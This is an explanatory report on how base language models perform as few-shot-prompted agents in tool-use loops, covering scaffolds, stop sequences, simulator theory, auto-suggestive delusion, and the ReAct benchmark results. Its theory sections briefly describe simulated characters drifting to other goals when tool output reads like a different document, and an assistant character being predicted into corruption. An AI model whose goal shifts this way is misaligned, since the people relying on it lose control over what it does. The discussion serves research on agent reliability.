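# How well base language models act as agents when few-shot prompted in tool-use loops

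## How a text predictor is made to act

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, the long first stage in which developers train a network to predict text. It has not been trained to follow instructions, hold a conversation or earn rewards. Few people use one, because the assistants that companies sell have all been trained further. A base model can still act as an agent if its prompt includes examples of the task and a program carries out the commands it writes. It can then search an encyclopedia, edit code or play a text game. How well it does this, and how consistently it pursues a goal, indicates how much of an AI agent's behavior comes from pretraining and how much from later training.

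### Pretraining, post-training and few-shot prompting

During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Training thus lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. This objective rewards true or useful continuations only to the extent that the training text tends to be true or useful. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats.

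Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers may train the model to imitate examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning when the examples are instructions with responses), or score its outputs and reinforce the ones that score well. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) similarly describes base models as generating text from their training data alone, without further optimization for instructions or safety.

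The line between base and post-trained models is less clear than it used to be. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a midtraining stage that many developers now place between pretraining and post-training. Ordinary pretraining text contains almost no agent interactions and is usually split into pieces of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, too short for a whole code repository. Midtraining adds long documents and a small share of agent trajectories, which are records of agents at work. A midtrained model still counts as a base model because it hasn't been tuned into an assistant, but it has had practice that a base model from 2020 lacked.

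A base model that receives a request for a translation may continue with a second request rather than the translation an assistant would give, because requests often come in lists. The usual remedy is a few-shot prompt, which places one or more worked examples before the new task so that the most probable continuation is another worked solution. The weights do not change, and the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

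Examples can also mislead a model. Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer (2025), in *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents*, tried few-shot prompts in an agent for a chip maker's laboratory and found that the models often copied irrelevant details, such as job numbers, from the examples into the live case. The researchers dropped the examples and relied on instructions, which suits an instruction-tuned model. A base model depends mostly on examples to show it what to do, so some risk of copying remains.

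Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, use a variant in which an instruction-tuned model takes the first three steps of the task and the base model continues from there, with those steps in its prompt. The researchers checked that the steps do not reveal the solution. The steps may still show the base model how the repository is laid out, which is a little more help than an example from another task would give.

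### One turn of the loop

The program around the model is called the scaffold. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most scaffolds still follow, in which written thoughts alternate with actions and their results. The invented prompt below follows this pattern, starting with one worked example and ending in the middle of a new task.

```
Task: Which file in the folder "recipes" is the oldest?
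Thought 1: I need the dates of the files.
Action 1: List[recipes]
Observation 1: soup.txt, 2019, 3 KB; bread.txt, 2016, 5 KB
Thought 2: The oldest file is bread.txt.
Action 2: Finish[bread.txt]

Task: Which file in the folder "letters" is the longest?
Thought 1:
```

The model continues the text, likely with "I need the sizes of the files", followed on a new line by "Action 1: List[letters]". The next words in the pattern would be "Observation 1:", but the scaffold has set that string as a stop sequence. When the string appears, the software that runs the model ends generation and returns only the text before it.

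Next a parser, a small piece of code that looks for a fixed pattern, extracts "List[letters]" from the returned text. The scaffold runs the command on the real folder and pastes the result into the prompt:

```
Observation 1: anna.txt, 2021, 4 KB; bank.txt, 2020, 19 KB
Thought 2:
```

The model then continues the longer prompt, presumably with "Finish[bank.txt]", and the scaffold ends the attempt. The ordered record of all thoughts, actions and observations is called the trajectory.

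The question-answering code that Yao (2023) released with *ReAct Prompting* is hardly more complicated. The model can search Wikipedia for an entry, look up a keyword in the current passage, or finish with an answer. Each call to the model produces up to 100 tokens and ends at the next "Observation" label. If the parser cannot find an action, the scaffold keeps the first line as the thought, adds the label "Action" and calls the model again for that one line. Even this early scaffold therefore repaired some of the model's formatting mistakes before they could count as failures. After seven turns without an answer, it submits an empty one.

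Newer scaffolds differ mostly in what they let the model do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the model writes one command per turn, and most commands are in Python or Bash, the language of the Linux command line. Qin and colleagues put the model's thoughts under headings and its commands between tags. They stop generation at the closing tag and allow 30 steps of up to 2,048 tokens each.

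How well a base model acts depends heavily on the format in which it writes its steps. Qin and colleagues tested the same base models with different formats on a random sample of 100 software bugs. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fixed 4.33% of the bugs per attempt when every step had to be in JSON, a strict data format full of brackets and quotation marks, and 33.00% when it used headings and tags. The same change raised MiMo-V2.5-Base, from the phone maker Xiaomi, from 14.67% to 42.00%. A layout that resembles text from the training data is easier for the model to continue. A low score for a base-model agent may therefore reflect the scaffold more than the model.

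A trajectory also grows with every turn, but the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Dobrovsky and colleagues therefore cut the accumulated record down to half of the available space. Any such rule discards part of the record, and the model loses access to that part because its only memory is its prompt.

### What happens without the stop sequence

Suppose the scaffold's author forgets the stop sequence. The model has no reason to halt after its action, because in the worked example an observation follows every action except the last. It continues the pattern:

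```
Thought 1: I need the sizes of the files.
Action 1: List[letters]
Observation 1: mother.txt, 2018, 6 KB; landlord.txt, 2020, 11 KB
Thought 2: The longest file is landlord.txt.
Action 2: Finish[landlord.txt]

Task: Which file in the folder "photos" is the newest?
```

No program has listed the folder, and the files mother.txt and landlord.txt do not exist. The model invented them, reasoned correctly from them to an answer, and then started writing another task. A parser that reads only the first action would ignore the invented data, but one that accepts the last action before the new task would submit the wrong answer.

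*VerlTool* (2025), a system for training agents that use tools, represents a trajectory as a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁ and so on up to aₙ, where each a is text from the model and each o is text from a tool. In a working loop, the model samples aᵢ given everything before it, and the environment supplies oᵢ. Without the stop sequence, the model generates oᵢ as well, and every later action then depends on a guessed tool output instead of a real one.

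Base models are prone to this because pretraining normally counts every token equally, so a model that learns from a terminal log learns to predict the computer's replies along with the person's commands. Agent training usually separates the two. *VerlTool* excludes tool outputs from the training objective, and Singhal and colleagues do the same in midtraining, having found that training on tool responses led to worse agents after fine-tuning.

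The standard defense against invented results is to stop generation at a set string. LangChain's *create_react_agent*, a function in a widely used library for building agents, adds the stop sequence "Observation:" by default. This can still fail. When Dobrovsky and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 3 models in their laboratory agent, generation did not stop at "Observation" and the loop broke, although another model, Mixtral, worked with the same prompt. They suspected that the models divide text into tokens differently, and worked around the problem by changing the label to "Response".

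### Simulator and simulacrum

Writers on AI alignment call the predicting model the simulator, and the character or process whose text it is producing a simulacrum. In the example above, the simulacrum is a methodical clerk who lists files before answering. If the worked example had shown a clerk who guesses, the same simulator would probably have produced a guesser. The goal of finding the longest file belongs to the clerk and not to the network, which would continue a saboteur's log by the same procedure. A simulacrum need not be a person. When the stop sequence is missing, the model simulates the folder too. The scaffold has the model simulate only the character, while a real computer provides the environment.

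### Which models are base models

Much of the evidence on base-model agents comes from a few models with confusingly similar names, and some well-known results come from models that are not base models.

| Model | Status | Where confusion arises |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B (Google) | Base model | Google later released instruction-tuned versions under the name Flan-PaLM |
| GPT-4-Base (OpenAI) | Base model | The GPT-4 that the public used had post-training |
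| davinci-002 (OpenAI) | Base model | Its name is one prefix away from text-davinci-002 |
| code-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | Base model, with some doubt | OpenAI removed the list that described it |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | Instruction-tuned | Papers often call it simply GPT-3 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (OpenAI) | Instruction-tuned | It takes plain text, as base models do |

It is unclear whether code-davinci-002 is a base model. OpenAI's former model index for researchers reportedly listed it as one, and *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (2023) classes it among standard language models with a next-token objective, as opposed to instruction-tuned models such as ChatGPT. However, some outside reconstructions of OpenAI's model family include a round of instruction tuning in its history. According to Microsoft's *Codex models and Azure OpenAI Service*, the Codex series,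 which includes code-davinci-002, descends from GPT-3 and was trained on natural language and billions of lines of code. The series is most capable in Python and can also write shell commands. This training probably helps code-davinci-002 write well-formed actions, so its results may overstate how well base models trained mostly on prose would do.

OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human raters gave the top mark. Many people assumed that OpenAI also used reinforcement learning, which was probably wrong, but the model had learned to follow instructions either way. Yao's code uses text-davinci-002, but the accompanying results table labels it "GPT-3 (davinci-002)". OpenAI later gave the name davinci-002 to a different model, which its *davinci-002* page describes as a replacement for the original GPT-3 base models, without training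 in instruction following. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also labels its davinci-002 as GPT-3, but this one is a base model. Comparing the two "GPT-3" results therefore means comparing a tuned model with an untuned one.

A model's interface does not show how it was trained. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct can look like a base model because both use OpenAI's older completions service, which accepts text and returns a continuation. OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct* page lists the model as compatible only with that service. But Microsoft's *gpt-35-turbo-16k* page puts gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's capabilities on a par with those of text-davinci-003, another instruction-tuned model.

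The word "base" also needs care with newer models, such as those in the Llama family, because nobody can rule out that their pretraining text included the output of other language models, some of it from tuned assistants. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* compares the older davinci-002 to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is free of fallout.

### Four questions about an agent

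The question of whether base models make good agents combines at least four others, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

A model can write valid actions and still fail most of its tasks. An action is valid if the parser can find a command in the model's output and that command exists. Qin and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source software, to test successive versions of a model during its pretraining. At the end of the second training stage, before the model had seen any agent-trajectory data, 97.06% of its tool calls were valid. Only 36.33% of its attempts led to a change that could be applied to the code, and 10.15% fixed the bug.

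Qin and colleagues also measured recovery from errors. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B actively tested its work in 85.90% of attempts, but after a failed test it made a valid new edit only 31.80% of the time. If a model submits its work before changing any file, or repeats the same command, their scaffold gives it one short hint before ending the attempt. They therefore measured recovery with a small amount of help, and the rate could be lower in a scaffold without hints.

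Success rates are a poor guide to whether an agent keeps to one goal. A benchmark states the goal at the start and checks the result at the end, which leaves little opportunity to see the agent take up a different goal on the way. But a base model keeps to a goal only as long as the text in its context supports it. If the scaffold trims away the task, or an observation contains a passage that reads like the start of a different document, the most probable continuation may come from a simulacrum with a different goal, and its actions could still be valid.

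## What theory predicts about agents simulated by a predictor

Several writers have tried to explain what kind of goal a base-model agent has and how long that goal should last. Two groups of researchers have used probability to work out what goes wrong when a model that predicts agents chooses the actions itself.

### Where the goal sits

The pseudonymous writer janus proposed the term "simulator" in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. As the blog Astral Codex Ten summarizes the argument, earlier writers on AI safety had expected a powerful AI to be an agent with a built-in goal, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. A base model fits none of these descriptions. Calling text completion its goal is like saying that the goal of physics is to make things happen according to physical law. However, the text it produces can still contain characters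 who have goals.

In one case janus described, a user asked a model a question and got a poor answer. The user then asked the same network how a super-smart AI would answer the question, and got a good answer. The second prompt specified a smarter character.

On this view, some simulated characters should pursue a goal more steadily than others, and a character can abruptly stop pursuing it when the scene changes. A character can still be stubborn, because if a log shows a persistent engineer, the engineer will likely keep persisting as the log continues.

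*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains how a simulated character acquires its goal. People's beliefs, desires and intentions shape what they write, so a model that predicts their words well must infer something about the writer. The model starts a text without assuming any particular writer, and each new token narrows the range of likely writers.

Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten statements by one author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small neural network on them without labeling the authors. Of the articles it then produced, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only the third type. A simple classifier could identify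 the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas fixed the starting state at the average for A articles, the network produced A statements 89% of the time. The network as a whole did not express one consistent set of beliefs, although many of its individual articles did.

This account implies that a goal becomes steadier as text from a consistent writer accumulates. It also implies limits. A person's full set of beliefs and goals would not have fitted into the few thousand tokens that a model could read in 2022. Models can now read more, but a long trajectory takes up part of that space. Reaching a goal can also require an arbitrarily long branching search, while the network does a fixed amount of computation per token, so a character can keep its goal and still fail to find the actions that serve it.

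Stating the goal helps to some extent. Andreas reports an experiment with TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers online are wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of true answers from about 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, put more weight on the lack of commitment. They use the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A language model in the first role keeps its answers consistent with each other without settling on an object, and when the guesser gives up, it names one that fits them all. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits equally well.

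Shanahan and colleagues argue that the character a model plays is as unsettled as the object it has supposedly chosen in a game of twenty questions. At any point the model holds a probability distribution, which they call a superposition, over all the characters that fit the text so far. An agent run twice from the same prompt can therefore pursue different goals, both consistent with the prompt. In twenty questions, an easy remedy is to have the model write the object down in a hidden monologue. The written thoughts in a ReAct prompt may settle the goal in the same way, because characters with other aims become less probable once "I need the sizes of the files" is in the context.

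Shanahan and colleagues also point out that later conversation can extend the original role or overwrite it. This seems to conflict with Andreas's account, in which more text gives the model a more specific picture of the writer. Which effect is stronger should depend on who wrote the added text. In a tool-use loop, much of it comes from web pages, files and error messages, whose writers had other purposes. A long attempt therefore adds both evidence for the original character and text that could suggest different ones. If the agent can send email or move money, a change of character also has consequences outside the conversation.

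Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend this account to post-trained models in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic. They argue that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A base model has no such default character, so an agent built on one needs a prompt that supplies it.

One experiment compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. Each model completed a message in which a user promises one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the result of the flip. One task was among those Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, and the other was one it strongly disfavors, such as helping to poison a city's water. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the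 time. It leaned the same way across 50 versions, even though it was predicting the user's words and not its own. The base model typically gave each result about 50% of the time.

The result fits the view that a base model has no preferences beyond those of the characters it simulates. The evidence is limited because the tasks came from a list of the finished model's preferences, so a base model with other preferences might have passed the same test.

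Marks and colleagues also describe two ways for a character to lose its goal. First, a model that predicts a story about a helpful assistant may also predict the assistant's corruption if the story calls for it, even though the character never planned it. Second, the model may stop simulating the character. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only "{prompt}", it replied with a long stretch of Python code, apparently because the word in braces looked like part of a program. Base models lack the extensive training in staying in character that Claude Opus 4.5 had.

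These accounts differ mainly on what post-training changes. Astral Codex Ten holds that a tuned model is still only a simulator, now simulating one character. Shanahan and colleagues confine their argument to base models and warn that the distinction between simulator and simulacrum may break down after further training. Marks and colleagues consider a range of views, from the network as a neutral simulation engine to the network as an alien agent that only plays the Assistant. In an intermediate view, a simple mechanism selects the character that best serves some trained purpose. They take the coin-flip result as evidence that a tuned model is no longer purely a predictor. These writers disagree far less about base models, and none of them says the base network itself has a goal.

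### The prize and the frog

In all these accounts, the model infers what kind of writer produced the text so far. In a tool-use loop, the model wrote part of that text itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) showed that the model draws wrong inferences from the part it wrote, even when it predicts its training data perfectly.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. Let Θ be the number of the box with the prize, A the box that someone opens, and O the result, which is +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box:

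P(Θ = 1) = P(Θ = 2) = 1/2

An expert who knows Θ always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and results, but the records leave out Θ. Before the expert acts, the model correctly gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model can infer that the prize is there, because the expert would not have opened it otherwise:

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = 1, and so P(O = +1 | A = 1) = 1

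This prediction is correct when the expert chooses the box. Now suppose the model chooses instead. It samples from its own prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin, and gets box 1. If it then conditions on A = 1 as before, it again computes a probability of 1 of finding the prize, as it would have for box 2. The true probability is 1/2, because a coin toss gives no information about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this error an auto-suggestive delusion.

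The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. In the theory of causation, an intervention sets a variable from outside and so cuts the link to its usual causes. The notation is do(A). The expert's choice depended on Θ, but the model's choice does not, so it leaves the probabilities for Θ where they were:

P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(Θ = 1) = 1/2

P(O = +1 | do(A = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

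The first term covers the case where the prize is in box 1, and the second covers the case where it is in box 2. The model opens the right box half the time in both calculations, so the delusion does not make its first choice worse. But because of the delusion, the model will generate everything after that choice as if it had the prize.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator without that knowledge then played three 20-round runs conditioning on its past pulls and three treating them as interventions. When it conditioned on its pulls, it tended to repeat them, and two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm. In one of these, it pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of the 20 rounds and collected five payouts.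 When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried several arms first, and all three runs ended mostly on the best one.

Failure did not correct the imitator because it counted its own pulls as evidence of which arm was best. Suppose it pulls arm 1 and gets nothing. A wrong arm is three times as likely as the best arm to pay nothing, so this result should cut the odds on arm 1, relative to any other arm, to a third of what they were. But an expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any particular other arm, so counting the pull as evidence multiplies the odds by six. Together, the pull and the failure double the odds. The probability that arm 1 is the best rises from 1/5 to 1/3 after one failure, 1/2 after two and 2/3 after three. If the imitator instead treats its pull as an intervention, the probability falls to 1/13 after the first failure. The early tool-using agents that repeated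 the same failed action showed a similar pattern, though other causes could produce it too.

The problem vanishes if the record includes Θ or if the expert acted only on what the record shows, because conditioning and intervening then give the same answer. It also becomes negligible when observations are informative enough to identify Θ. Suppose the best arm paid out 99% of the time and the others 1%. A single failure would then cut the odds that an arm is best to about 6% of their previous value, even after the mistaken sixfold boost, and the imitator would soon try another arm.

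Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to train the error out. The learner chooses an action, and the attempt continues from that choice. An expert who can see the hidden variable then shows what the right action would have been, and training makes that action more probable. During training, the learner's own choices contain no clues about the hidden variable, so it doesn't learn to treat them as evidence. The drawback is that every attempt needs an expert.

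### The stock trader and the three cards

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the delusion with a stock trader. The trader has private information that always shows whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and buys before a rise and sells before a fall. The model sees only the trades and the profits, so in its data every trade makes money. When the model trades by itself, it chooses at random between buying and selling and makes money half the time, but it predicts a profit with certainty every time.

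They suggest that the same thing happens when a language model answers a question about a research paper whose author it does not know. It guesses "Maxwell" and then continues as if Maxwell were the author, because a person would normally have written the name only after looking it up.

The paper also introduces a second fault, predictor-policy incoherence, which concerns the future and can arise without hidden facts about the world. In a three-round card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each round. Playing three diamonds is the best plan because it always earns a reward of 1. Playing a heart in the first round earns the same reward with probability 1/2, whatever the player does later. Starting with a diamond and then playing at least one heart earns nothing.

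A model learns the game from players who choose every card at random. Half of them start with a diamond, and a quarter of those go on to play two more. Half start with a heart, and half of those get the reward. To make the model play well, its user asks for the moves of a player who gets the reward, R. By Bayes' rule, the chance that such a player started with a diamond is

P(diamond first | R) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = (1/8) / (3/8) = 1/3

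The model therefore picks a diamond, the best first card, only a third of the time. That is exactly the share of winners in the data who started with a diamond, but the share is low because most of the random players who started with one ruined their chances later. The model would not, because after a diamond the only way to get the reward is to play two more, and it does that every time. It chooses its first card as if it would make the random players' later mistakes.

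Asking for success helps overall. The model gets the reward 2/3 of the time, compared with 3/8 for the random players it learned from. However, the model chooses the better first card less often than the random players, who choose it half the time.

An agent with this fault will be too cautious. It will tend to avoid plans that work only after several good moves in a row, because most people in its data who tried such plans failed to complete them.

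### Retraining on the agent's own attempts

Both faults arise because the training data describe agents other than the model. Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining the model on its own attempts removes these faults, if the data include the real outcomes of those attempts.

In principle, one round of retraining on the model's own records is enough to correct the delusion. The expert's actions depended on hidden facts, but the model acted without knowing them, so in its own records the actions and the hidden facts are independent. After retraining on its own stock trades, the model has seen purchases lead to profit half the time and to loss half the time, so it predicts the two outcomes with equal probability. This requires that the hidden facts vary afresh between attempts and that someone record what actually happened. The model makes no more money than before, because it still does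 not know which way the stock will move.

Incoherence takes repeated rounds. In each round the model plays, its developers keep the attempts that earned the reward, and the model trains on those. If πₖ(a | s) is the chance of taking action a in situation s after k rounds, the next policy is

πₖ₊₁(a | s) = πₖ(a | s, R)

In the card game, the model starts with a diamond 1/3 of the time and then always wins. It starts with a heart 2/3 of the time and wins half of those games. Among its winning games, the share that start with a diamond is

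(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2

The next round gives (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the one after that gives (2/3) / (2/3 + 1/6) = 4/5. The odds on the diamond double each round because a diamond now wins twice as often as a heart.

| Rounds of retraining | Chance of a diamond first | Chance of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
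| 4 | 8/9 | 17/18 |

The general proof follows the same logic. In a game with one move, each action's probability after k rounds is proportional to its starting probability times its success rate to the power k. The probability of a worse action relative to the best one therefore shrinks toward zero. In a longer game, the last move improves first, because no later mistakes can affect its success rate. Once later play is nearly perfect, an earlier move's success rate is close to the best that move can achieve, so the same argument applies to each earlier move in turn, back to the first.

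The proof assumes a finite game whose state the agent can see, a reward that is either won or lost at the end, and a perfect fit in every round. Every action must also have a nonzero chance of occurring at the start. This last condition matters in practice because a finite sample of attempts may never include a good plan that starts out very unlikely. If the plan starts at odds of one in a million and the odds double each round, it takes about 20 rounds to reach even odds.

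Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text enters a web corpus and the model is trained on that corpus again, it will only confirm its own delusions. Agent logs with genuine tool output should still help where plain generated text would not, because they record the outcomes of the model's actions. The log of a failed trade includes the loss, whereas a page on which a model names Maxwell as the author contains nothing to correct a mistake.

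### The experiments with small models

Douglas and colleagues tested both claims on Decision Transformers, sequence models that read the desired result at the start of an attempt and then generate the moves. The first test used a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches stayed the same, and those of the other five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code and never needed more than 15 moves, but the model could learn only the ten fixed switches. The model then played by itself, and the researchers labelled the attempts that didn't open the lock as failures and trained it further on the labelled attempts.

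The researchers measured the delusion as the gap between the model's predicted chance that the lock would open and the true chance. The gap fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773, about an eighth of its original size, but the share of locks opened rose only from 16.28% to 17.05%. A model trained only on random play opened 0.05%, so the expert records helped greatly despite the delusion they caused.

A player who sets the ten known switches and then flips each of the others once tries 6 of the 32 possible settings, which would open about 19% of locks. Both versions of the model scored a little below that. Retraining thus made the predictions much more honest, which is all the theory predicts. It apparently did not teach the model to work through the remaining settings.

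The second test was tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random. The model learned from all 255,168 possible games and then played games in which it was asked to win. The researchers recorded 10,000 of these games and trained the model on them, then repeated both steps once. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. The incoherence measure compares the model's moves when asked to win with its moves when not asked, and is zero when they agree.

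| Model asked for a win | Score, moving first | Score, moving second | Incoherence, moving first | Incoherence, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.7125 | 0.6150 | 4.4800 | 6.0625 |
| After one round | 0.8225 | 0.6775 | 4.0475 | 5.1950 |
| After two rounds | 0.8325 | 0.6825 | 4.6250 | 5.6775 |

The scores rose, mostly in the first round. Incoherence fell in the first round but rose again in the second, ending above its starting value for the model that moved first. The proof guarantees coherence only in the limit, so these results don't contradict it. But they don't show whether the better play came from more coherence or from practice at winning positions.

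### Why more of the same data does not help

More data would not change these estimates, because they are already true of the data. A million more records of the stock trader would still show a profit on every trade, and a million more random card games would still give the figure of 1/3. A bigger network would only reproduce these numbers more exactly.

Ortega and colleagues show that even a complete set of the expert's records would not be enough to correct the model. If the developer uses a record in which the expert opened box 1, and the model chooses box 2, the record does not show what would have happened next. The developer could switch to a record in which the expert opened box 2, but in that record the prize was in box 2. The expert never guessed wrong, so no record shows the result of a wrong guess.

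Different data can reduce this incoherence. If a fifth of the players in the card game are experts who always play three diamonds and the rest still play at random, the chance that a winner started with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 3/5. A few-shot prompt may work the same way, since worked examples by a skilled agent make it more likely that a skilled agent is writing. Douglas and colleagues therefore expect incoherence to be worst where nothing in the prompt can single out competent agents.

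The agent trajectories that developers now add during midtraining should help against delusions. A language-model agent acts almost entirely on the text in its context, so a record that keeps all of that text leaves few hidden variables. But keeping only the successful trajectories brings the problem back, because every guess left in the dataset turned out right, and an agent that guessed luckily looks the same in the record as one that knew.

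### From toy games to tool output

Unlike the box-opener, a language model in a tool-use loop gets a real observation after every action. In many tasks this brings it close to the harmless case. For example, an agent that lists a folder before naming the longest file has already seen the hidden variable when it answers. The delusion should therefore be mild when the agent looks before it acts and tool output is frequent and clear.

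The problem should be worse when the agent acts first. Programmers often edit a file after reading it in another window or talking to a colleague, and the public record shows only the edit. A base model trained on such records may edit a function it has never opened, and its next steps will then assume that the function exists and works as the edit implies. If the tool reports that there is no such function, the error is as informative as the 99% machine, and the model will probably recover. If the edit succeeds, nothing in the context contradicts the assumption. A vague test failure falls between these cases, and the model's earlier confidence could outweigh that evidence, as it did for the gambler.

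The thoughts an agent writes down can help or hurt its later steps. When the model writes "The bug must be in the parser", this may be a guess, but people usually write such a sentence after some investigation, so the model will tend to continue as if there had been one. "I don't know where the bug is, so I will search for it" describes a writer who has no more information than the model, so imitating that writer is safe. This suggests choosing few-shot examples in which the agent checks its facts and sometimes turns out to be wrong.

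Tool output offers less protection against incoherence, because the error comes from the model's prediction of its own later actions, which no tool can report in advance. A base-model agent might choose a small patch over a better but longer repair, because most writers in its training data would have gotten the longer one wrong. The agent's earlier steps may also shift that prediction. The better those steps are, the more probable a capable writer becomes, and the next action changes to match.

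It is uncertain how large either effect is in a full-sized language model. The tic-tac-toe model had 2.68 million parameters, and Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models to future work. Unlike a Decision Transformer, a base model also receives no explicit signal for success, so the figure of 1/3 has no direct counterpart. A delusion would produce the poor recovery from failed tests that Qin and colleagues measured, but so would training data that rarely showed anyone recovering from a failed test. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to give a model the same mistaken edit twice, once as its own action and once as a tool's report of what another program did. If the model recovers more often in the second case, presenting the edit as the model's own action contributes to the poor recovery.

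## Agents built on pretrained models in 2022 and 2023

In 2022, researchers began to connect large pretrained models to tools, games and robots. These agents answered questions from Wikipedia, shopped in a simulated store, tidied simulated kitchens, stacked blocks and played Minecraft. The researchers usually added software that checked, filtered or carried out the model's suggestions. The agents' success rates therefore reflect both the model and this software, and how much the model contributes varies widely between systems.

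### Thoughts as a kind of action

ReAct leaves more to the model than most of the other systems do. At step t an agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which holds its observations and actions so far, and it chooses its next action from a set A. Yao and colleagues enlarged this set to

Â = A ∪ L

where L contains every possible piece of text. An action from L is a thought. It changes nothing in the environment and brings back no observation. Its only effect is to join the context, where it can influence later choices. A thought can split a goal into steps, record which step is finished or recall where people usually keep desk lamps.

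An agent could hardly learn to use such a large set by trial and error, so the method needs a model that already writes sensible text. Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B. They wrote the examples by solving tasks themselves and typing their thoughts next to their actions. The prompt had six examples for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia articles, and three for FEVER, where the task is to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim. It had two for each type of household task in the text game ALFWorld, and one for WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products.

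The comparison prompts use the same examples with parts removed. The action-only prompt leaves out the thoughts. The chain-of-thought prompt leaves out the actions and observations, so the model reasons from memory. A stronger version samples 21 chains of thought and takes the most common answer.

| Method with PaLM-540B | HotpotQA, exact answers | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7% | 57.1% |
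| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Majority of 21 chains | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Actions only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, then majority vote | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, then ReAct | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| Best trained systems | 67.5% | 89.5% |

Prompting the model to write thoughts as well as actions raised its scores by about two points on both tests. But on HotpotQA, the agent with access to Wikipedia did slightly worse than the same model without it, partly because the researchers deliberately kept the search tool weak. The tool returned only the first five sentences of an article, and only if the model gave the exact title.

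Combining ReAct with the majority vote gave the best results. The scaffold switched to the majority vote if ReAct had no answer after seven steps (five on FEVER), or to ReAct if no answer received at least half of the votes. A higher step limit would hardly have helped, since only 0.84% of the successful HotpotQA attempts used all seven steps.

Thoughts made a larger difference in the two tasks that require many actions. In ALFWorld, the player types commands to reach a goal such as putting a clean knife on a countertop. A game can have more than 50 locations and take a skilled player more than 50 steps. In WebShop, the agent succeeds if it buys a product that meets every requirement in the instruction.

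| Agent | ALFWorld, 134 new games | WebShop, 500 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 45% (best of six prompt sets) | 30.1% |
| ReAct | 70.9% (best of six), 57% (average) | 40.0% |
| Imitation learning | 37% (best of eight runs) | 29.1% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | not tested | 28.7% |
| Human experts | not tested | 59.6% |

The trained agents learned from far more examples. The ALFWorld agent was trained on about 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task, and the WebShop agents on 1,012 human trajectories. The WebShop agent that used reinforcement learning was also trained on 10,587 instructions.

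The figure of 70.9% somewhat overstates typical performance because it comes from the best set of prompts. Yao and colleagues wrote three examples for each type of task and tried every ordered pair of them. The worst set reached 48% and the average was 57%, so the choice and order of two examples shifted the result by up to about 23 points. Someone who wrote a single prompt should have expected a result near the average. Still, the worst ReAct set beat the best action-only set.

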